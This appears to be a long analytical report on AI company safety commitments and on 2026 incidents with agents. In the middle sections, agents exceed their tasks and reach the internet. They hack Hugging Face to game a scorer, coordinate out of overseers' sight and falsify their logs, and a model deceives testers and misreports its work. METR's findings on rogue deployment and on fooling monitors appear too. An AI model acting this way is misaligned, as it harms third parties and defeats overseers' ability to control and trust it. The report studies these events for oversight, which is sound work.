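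Some entries reveal much more than others. Any company will keep a promise to tell the public what its models can do, because that is advertising. So give each entry two more numbers:

- cost, from 1 (the company would have done it anyway) to 3 (it had to give up months of progress or a large share of its resources)
- checkability, from 1 (outsiders have only the company's word) to 3 (they can see for themselves)

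Multiplying the two gives a weight between 1 and 9. The company's score is the weighted average of its marks. A company that keeps 20 promises with a weight of 1 and breaks 5 with a weight of 6 has kept 80% of its promises, but its score is only 20 / (20 + 30) = 40%.

A company could protect its score under this method by making only vague promises, because a promise that nobody can check has little weight even if the company breaks it. Uncheckable promises are therefore worth counting separately.

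### The White House promises of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary promises to the White House about testing, security and openness. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. Two of the researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the others with their colleagues.

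The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which joined a year after the first group, came last with 13%. OpenAI led Anthropic by a single indicator, which means little because the scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of the scores.

Companies did best on the promises that took the least effort to keep. All 16 reported what their models could do, but only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting insider threats. The average score for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is too high to match its scores for individual companies.) Labelling AI-made images and sound had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies without models that generate them automatically got full marks.

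A zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that a company had kept its promise. The company may, for example, protect its model weights well but have good reasons not to describe how. Some positive scores are generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child abuse. The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything, since the companies might have done the same without them.

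### The Seoul promises and the Safety Index

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish policies for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. That month The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of them, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully kept their promise. The standard was strict, since a single missing component counted as failure. The Midas Project also found strengths in the policies of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that only pretend to be aligned.

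METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* now lists policies from at least ten of the original signatories. But publishing a policy is the easiest part of the promise, and it doesn't show that the company follows the policy.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more of what companies do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the July 2026 edition, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. One of the six graded areas was existential safety, meaning how well a company is preparing for AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

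| Company | White House indicators met by the end of 2024 | Safety Index grade, July 2026 | Grade for existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | C | D+ |
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | D+ |
| Google (Google DeepMind in the Index) | 77% | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F |

The same three companies ranked highest in both exercises, which used different methods. Since the winter 2025 edition of the Index, OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta has risen from D to D+.

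The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain limits. The same four had reversed bans on military use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the Index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

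These grades partly reflect the opinions of the people who gave them. The institute has campaigned for a pause in AI development, and at least two of the seven reviewers founded groups that campaign on AI. The Index also rewards openness, so a company's grade can change because it discloses more. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five companies answered the survey for the first time in the winter edition. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warns that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model performs.

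### Four broken or disputed promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to getting 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

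OpenAI had disbanded the team by then, less than a year after announcing it. The company said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research. Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do on safety and was committed to doing it.

The wording of the promise allowed OpenAI to use the computing power evenly over the four years or leave most of it until the fourth. The share would also shrink as the company grew. If its computing power tripled, 20% of the old total would be less than 7% of the new one. Strictly, OpenAI has until July 2027 to use the full amount, but it doesn't seem to have published figures showing how much it has used so far.

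In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 without a system card, the safety report it usually publishes with a major new model. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model and didn't need one, though it published some safety results a month later. The version of the 2023 promises that OpenAI signed covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so the company probably didn't break its promise, although it departed from its usual practice.

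Google has a weaker defence for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it introduced in March 2025 as its most intelligent model. It published a short model card about three weeks later and a more detailed report after that. Google said the first release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety, but the public was already using it. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including AISI, had examined the model. Google did publish the documentation, so this promise deserves half a mark.

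DeepSeek released its v3.2 model in December 2025 with a technical report that included no safety test results. The company had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul promises, but a year earlier it had joined other Chinese companies in making similar commitments, including to safety testing and more openness. DeepSeek had published safety results for an earlier model, R1, and may have tested v3.2 without publishing the results. It doesn't appear to have explained the omission, which matters more than it would for most models because DeepSeek published the weights and can't recall them.

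### Anthropic holds back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and said it wouldn't make the model generally available. It gave access to a limited group so that its members could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. The group included Apple, Google and Microsoft and grew to about 150 organisations, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026).

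Anthropic lost sales and part of its lead as a result. Later the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public, and it did about as well as Mythos in AISI's hacking tests. Anthropic also offered Mythos users up to $100 million in free usage, though the computing power probably cost the company less. After that, customers would pay $25 per million tokens (pieces of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* concludes that Mythos was still a product and that scarcity helped justify its premium price. It also asks whether Anthropic was reusing the marketing behind GPT-2.

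Anthropic may also have lacked the chips to serve everyone. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) reports that days earlier the company had stopped its subscribers from using Claude through some outside tools. Its website had also been up only 98.73% of the time over the previous 90 days, or about 27 hours of outages. If Anthropic couldn't have served many more customers anyway, it gave up fewer sales than it seemed to.

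Outsiders could check how dangerous Claude Mythos was more easily than they could check Anthropic's motive for restricting it. AISI ran its own tests of the model, and Anthropic published a 244-page report on it, its first for a model it wasn't selling to the public, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* (2026) described the evidence of danger as much more solid than it had been for GPT-2. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, reached a similar view in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute complained that Anthropic hadn't compared Mythos with conventional tools for finding flaws, or said how often the model reported flaws that weren't there.

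Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, on June 9, nine weeks after the announcement. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Mythos-Class Models After Developing Safeguards* (2026) reported that the company had used the time to build protections against misuse. The unrestricted version remained available only to selected users. The delay was short, but even a few weeks are useful when the purpose is to let software companies fix flaws before attackers find them.

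### OpenAI pauses training

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that OpenAI had never before paused development because of safety concerns. The pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra was at the Critical threshold. Forlini notes that OpenAI had committed in its own framework to pausing at that threshold while it worked on safeguards. This is a rare case of a company reaching a limit in its policy and doing roughly what it had promised.

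OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but didn't give a total. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the hack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company with $6.7 billion in quarterly revenue. The delay to research may have cost much more, but outsiders can't estimate that cost without knowing the original schedule.

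刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, quotes online commenters who wondered whether OpenAI's two-week training pause was marketing, or whether AI companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI had some reason to want an excuse, because its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter and investors were disappointed with its sales. But those losses also made a real pause harder to afford, so they don't show which explanation is right.

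The pause didn't noticeably delay the next product. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks after the announcement, and Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* reported that it came less than two months after the previous major models. Altman had said the pause would affect later releases.

In September, a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet, even though OpenAI had spent the August pause strengthening the barriers around its models. OpenAI stopped training again, this time for 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in the services that still had some connection to the internet, and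 that the agents found ways through almost all of them. The August work had clearly missed a lot, but OpenAI did stop a second time when it found a problem, which is better evidence of its intentions than the first pause alone.

OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on October 1, so the largest run may have begun by now. Outsiders have confirmed only part of the security work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another safety group, Redwood Research, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired the ones affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the repairs.

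OpenAI has also published figures showing how quickly its models are getting better at predicting text. Such figures could in principle reveal a slowdown. But they come from the company's internal code and outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model deceived testers more than its predecessor had, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. It was also less likely to give up on a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was difficult to make a model persistent and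 still keep it within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

The decision left OpenAI without an upgrade to its best model, but only for several weeks. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* shows that the company also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to hold the model back too, because businesses don't want software that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The timing was also convenient, since the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). Still, OpenAI was publicly admitting that its new flagship model deceives people, which makes publicity a less likely motive.

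The Wall Street Journal had reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was planned for October, and anyone could see that it didn't come out that month. But outsiders have only OpenAI's account of the test results that led to the decision not to release it then.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, seven weeks after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) noted that OpenAI was raising money at the time and that Anthropic was about to go public. In a passage Zvi quotes, OpenAI reported that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing its work. This resembles one of the faults that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1. OpenAI would have to publish results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests to show how much it had fixed in those seven weeks.

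### Scoring one restraint and one failure

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra and the 20% promise show how the method works on a single company.

| Promise by OpenAI | Mark | Cost | Checkability | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026: require stronger evidence of alignment (GPT-6.1 Astra) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| July 2023: spend 20% of its computing power on controlling very capable AI | 0 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

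GPT-6.1 Astra gets full marks because OpenAI held the model back after it failed the company's tests. It scores 2 for how much OpenAI gave up, because the company lost weeks rather than months. It also scores 2 for checkability, because outsiders could see that OpenAI hadn't released the model but couldn't see the tests.

The 20% promise scores 0, based on evidence from former insiders. It scores 3 for cost because it would have been very expensive to keep. It scores 2 for checkability because outsiders never saw OpenAI's accounts but did see the team close and heard Leike's complaint.

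OpenAI scores 4/10, or 40%, on these two entries. A more generous reader might give half a mark for the 20% promise, since OpenAI has done alignment research elsewhere and the four years aren't over. That would raise the score to 7/10. A harsher reader might rate the cost of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra at only 1, because a better model followed so soon, and the score would fall to 2/8, or 25%.

Two entries are far too few to judge a company, and the result from a list of 20 or 30 would depend less on any one choice. Better disclosure would also narrow the range. Anthropic has told investors what share of its research computing went to safety in one sample week. If OpenAI published the same figure for every quarter since July 2023, readers could check whether it kept its 20% promise without relying on former employees.

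## Checking control over models used inside the company

A company's strongest models are usually unreleased and used only by its own staff. When METR studied Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, much of the company's research relied on three unreleased models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The first finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November. Staff who used the most capable one estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

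Control matters most while models are used inside the company, because they work close to the code, passwords and chips that the company uses to build their successors. Staff also switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do. Few outsiders are watching, and some safety frameworks set few limits before release. In a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, wrote that outsiders struggle to judge the pace of progress because most research happens inside the companies.

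### How OpenAI missed the signs

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the trouble began in May, when OpenAI was training research models that it didn't plan to release. Many of them worked as agents in sandboxes, with no internet access and no permitted way to contact each other. On May 12 an agent left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a file it needed for its task. Others found the note and added their own, and the service became an unofficial message board. By May 26 some agents had also reached the internet.

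OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice. The table combines the dates from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its longer technical report.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access | Nothing that stopped the activity |
| June 27 | An alert about agents scanning the internal network | Traced it to a cybersecurity test and the message board, but advised that the test needn't stop |
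| July 5 | The shared service had crashed, and an intruder had taken administrator control of it | Rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests, and linked them to the attack the next day |

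The people who investigated the June 27 alert knew about the message board. Eight days later, the leaders handling the crash did not know the board existed or how much the agents were communicating. They closed the security holes they had found and restarted the tests. Rebuilding the service happened to erase the message board, but the agents had set up a new one by July 8.

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off their access before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, eight weeks after its agents first reached the internet.

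### What the agents were doing

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the new message board between July 8 and July 13. These agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents for these tests, so most were not involved. About 95% of those involved were copies of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

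OpenAI had set the agents hacking exercises, some of which were impossible. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board were among these 198. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one: (93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47.

Agents stuck on these exercises looked for a way to fool the program that scored their work, and broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how that program worked. They were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include.

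In their written reasoning, many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Some refused to take part, but of 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board, more than 90% soon joined. A request from another agent could be enough to persuade them. For example, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code, then treated a message telling it to go ahead as permission.

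METR also found that about 7% of the agents whose records it examined had falsified part of the record of their actions. These cases were small experiments, apparently meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. Even so, a company that uses its agents' records to investigate an incident needs a copy that the agents can't alter.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI restricted access to the research model and, by July 25, had stopped all training and use of it and of models derived from it. It moved risky work into stronger sandboxes and restricted internet access across its research systems. It is also training models to stop and report a broken task instead of looking for a way around it.

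The biggest gap was in monitoring. OpenAI already had programs that read the written reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate may be too favourable, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

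On June 27, the test continued because the people on call saw no need to stop it. Staff are now also expected to pause the activity after any alert of the most severe kind, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, so a pause could take about an hour. That would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took more than two days to get from their first message to the attack. It may be too slow for more capable agents, and OpenAI is working on automatic shutdowns. METR didn't investigate whether any of these changes would work.

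### METR's earlier warning

A few months earlier, METR had looked for this kind of danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its Frontier Risk Report. The companies gave METR access to their strongest internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and confidential information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission.

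METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small operation but couldn't make it robust. They couldn't hide a large one if the company actively investigated, or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to become substantially easier for the agents within months.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but were much worse at strategy and at avoiding detection. METR also collected incidents from the companies' public reports, their private disclosures and its own tests, and rated each for how far the agent knowingly overstepped its task and how much it did to conceal that. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent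 had done anything extreme to gain lasting power.

The companies' monitors varied in quality but had caught many real cases of harmful behaviour. A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they could also have read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. The monitors therefore depend on models continuing to write down their plans, which AISI's later results make less certain.

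July's events fit METR's assessment fairly well. The agents' operation was much larger than "small" suggests, but it wasn't robust. Activity dropped sharply when many of their runs ended on July 12, and OpenAI shut down the rest once it understood what was happening. The agents went unnoticed for so long mainly because nobody was looking for them.

### Similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. On July 23 it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which a model might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left a connection open.

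In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It did this in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. The first two organisations that Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed anything.

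These incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed. Someone who read 300 of those runs, picked at random, would have had about a 1.3% chance of finding any of the six. Anthropic had usually checked only a sample of its test records, and only afterwards. A company that reads 10% of its records will miss an incident confined to a single run nine times out of ten.

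The full review missed a fourth incident, from January. It came to light in August while Anthropic was gathering records for METR, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. It now thought the models had explained away evidence that the internet was real and had been willing to risk harm to finish their task. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still carried on, and stopped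 only when the evidence was unmistakable.

Meta announced on August 5 that one of its models had also hacked another company during a test, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). In a letter to Meta's chief executive, the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) noted that Irregular had run this test too, and that internet access had again been left on by mistake. Two frontier developers had therefore relied on the same supplier and been affected by the same kind of error, so their safety measures were less independent than they looked from outside.

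Agents can cause trouble in ordinary office work as well. The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* reports that a Meta engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question. The agent posted an answer on an internal forum without permission, and another employee followed its advice. For nearly two hours, unauthorised staff could see sensitive company and user data. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, but said nobody had misused any user data. The incident didn't involve hacking, so security tests alone wouldn't reveal this kind of risk.

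### Can better safeguards fix this?

Ross McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, argues that these incidents were failures of containment and that familiar security principles still decide the outcome. Good evidence supports this view. Anthropic believes its incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI found that its agents could be more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when given the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. All of the hacking incidents happened in tests that asked models to hack, with some of the usual safeguards turned off.

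Newer models may also behave better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time, which is a large improvement but still far from safe.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, was more alarmed. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. They got back onto the internet within days of the July repairs, and in September another OpenAI model got out despite the work done in August.

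Anthropic's experience is just as worrying, because the company had been working hard on the problem. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that this work did not cover its tests, especially those run by outside partners. Before the freeze, Anthropic had been producing new tasks faster than it could check them, and its reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

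Better safeguards could have prevented each of these incidents, so McKerchar is right about the individual faults. But a company has to find such faults before they lead to an incident, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic repeatedly failed to. OpenAI took eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident. On this evidence, control was lagging behind capability even at companies that were trying to keep up. The best sign that they are catching up would be a steady fall in the time it takes somebody to stop a model after its first unauthorised action.

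### What to ask about internal deployment

Blunt Rochester sent Meta a long list of questions, and METR has proposed others for investigations after an incident, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The list below draws on both sets of questions and on what went wrong in 2026.

- How long have staff been using the company's strongest model, and how much more capable is it than anything the public can use?
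- Which safeguards on the public version are missing from the internal one? Who can approve switching them off?
- What share of internal activity do monitors check while it is happening, including tests and training? "Most coding work" would have been a true answer at OpenAI before July, and it would have left out the tests where the attack began.
- When an alert arrives, does work stop until somebody shows that it is safe, or continue until somebody shows that it isn't? Who can approve a restart?
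- Do the people who investigate security faults talk to those who study the models' behaviour? At OpenAI, knowledge of the message board didn't reach the leaders who needed it.
- Does the company confirm that a test can be solved and that its sandbox is closed before each run? Does it hold outside testing firms to the same standard?
- How long did the last serious incident go unnoticed, and who found it? It is a bad sign if the victim did.
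- Has the company searched all its old records for similar cases, or only a sample?
- Whom did it tell, and how quickly, beyond anyone the law required it to inform?
- Has it found out why the model misbehaved, and has anyone outside the company tested whether the remedy works?

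## Finding out who can stop a project or report a problem

After each incident in 2026, the company's own managers decided when to stop work and when to restart it. Directors can overrule managers, while employees and outside evaluators can warn the public. Whether any of them would do so depends on what legal power they have, how much they find out, and what happens to them if they act.

### OpenAI's board

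On November 17, 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal power to do this, and investors had no vote. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

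The directors had also known too little. One of them, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board found that the old board had acted within its powers, and had done so because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about the safety of OpenAI's products. The episode therefore wasn't a test of whether directors would stop a dangerous project, but it suggests that directors who tried to would have to explain their reasons to the staff quickly, which the 2023 board failed to do.

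When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took a stake of about a quarter in a new public benefit corporation that runs the business. The foundation's control comes from its power to appoint the company's directors and remove them at any time, not from the size of its stake. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own safety framework would allow it. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions.

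These powers are strong as written, but the terms mention releases specifically, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly copies of a model OpenAI didn't plan to release. When OpenAI reorganised, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation's directors would often have to overrule themselves. The committee doesn't appear to have publicly blocked anything management wanted to do. If it tried, staff would have even more money at stake than they did in 2023.

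### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic gives some of the power over its board to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trustees hold a special class of shares, Class T, which at first let them elect one of five directors. That number was due to rise to two and then three, a majority, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. The trustees also choose their own successors.

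To stop a project the chief executive wanted, the trustees would first have to find out about it, then persuade or replace the directors they had chosen. The board would then have to overrule or dismiss the chief executive, because the trust can't dismiss him directly, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* This process could work in a long dispute about the company's direction, but it is too slow for deciding whether to stop a training run within hours.

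The trustees depend on Anthropic for most of what they know. Since April 2026 they have been able to request outside reviews of its risk reports, but they had not done so when The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* examined one of the reports. METR has reviewed parts of several reports anyway, so the trustees may have seen no need to ask.

The November listing left the trust with its majority and gave the founders control of most other votes. The seven founders own a company called Founder LLC, which holds one share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. A majority of the founders decides how to vote that share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, so four people can control it. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote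 through ordinary shares, Financial Express reports. If all seven voted together, they would have about 61%:

50.1% + 7 × 1.6% ≈ 61%.

Shareholders who want the company to slow down therefore can't outvote the founders, any more than those who want it to hurry can.

Because the trust controls a majority of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from some rules on independent directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that nominates directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official.

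The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they elect can have one. For example, Financial Express lists a proposed purchase of $3 million in shares by Liddell, a member of the safety committee. Owning those shares would give Liddell something to lose if a model is late, though it doesn't prove that Liddell would put the share price first.

The listing also made it easier for shareholders to sue. Anthropic's directors have to balance profit against the public good, but under Delaware law only shareholders can go to court to enforce that duty. They used to need 2% of the shares, which would cost about $35 billion at the value Anthropic reached on its first day of trading. Now that the company is listed, $2 million worth is enough. People who might suffer in an AI disaster still can't sue under this rule unless they own enough stock.

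The trust's 2023 rules also allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anyone relying on the trust should check whether the current charter still allows this and how many votes it would take. The trust has not faced a crisis like OpenAI's. If it replaced the board to stop a project, the founders who run Anthropic's computing, science and interpretability research could resign, and many of their staff might follow.

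Other developers' directors are less independent. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold slightly more than half of the votes at its parent company. Elon Musk has similar control of SpaceX, which absorbed xAI.

### What more than 1,100 employees asked for

In November 2023, employees showed that they can overrule a board if enough of them threaten to leave. They used that power to bring back a chief executive, and no comparable group has yet used it to stop a project.

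In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, staff at nearly a dozen companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that AI research done by AI could speed up until people can't understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier". One published version has 1,171 signatures.

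Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* points out that the employees' letter only asks for preparations, although some headlines called it a demand for a slowdown. This made it easier for people with different views on how dangerous AI is or when to act to sign it. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI laboratory, so ordinary employees took little risk by signing. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. Meta declined to comment, according to Gold's (2026) *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

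The letter is good evidence that worry about the pace of AI is common among people who build it, but weaker evidence that they would refuse to take part. The signatories asked a government to act, but they didn't threaten to leave or promise to do anything themselves. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

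A protest against a particular decision is a harder test. About 600 Google employees reportedly opposed an agreement with the Pentagon on classified AI work, and the company signed it anyway. *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, spent months asking for stronger limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and then resigned.

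### Three resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years working on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that he had moved to safety research a week earlier and left two months before his Anthropic shares were due to vest. In his resignation posts, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully grasped what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed they must build powerful AI first because nobody else would act responsibly. He urged researchers to ask for different conditions, and thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

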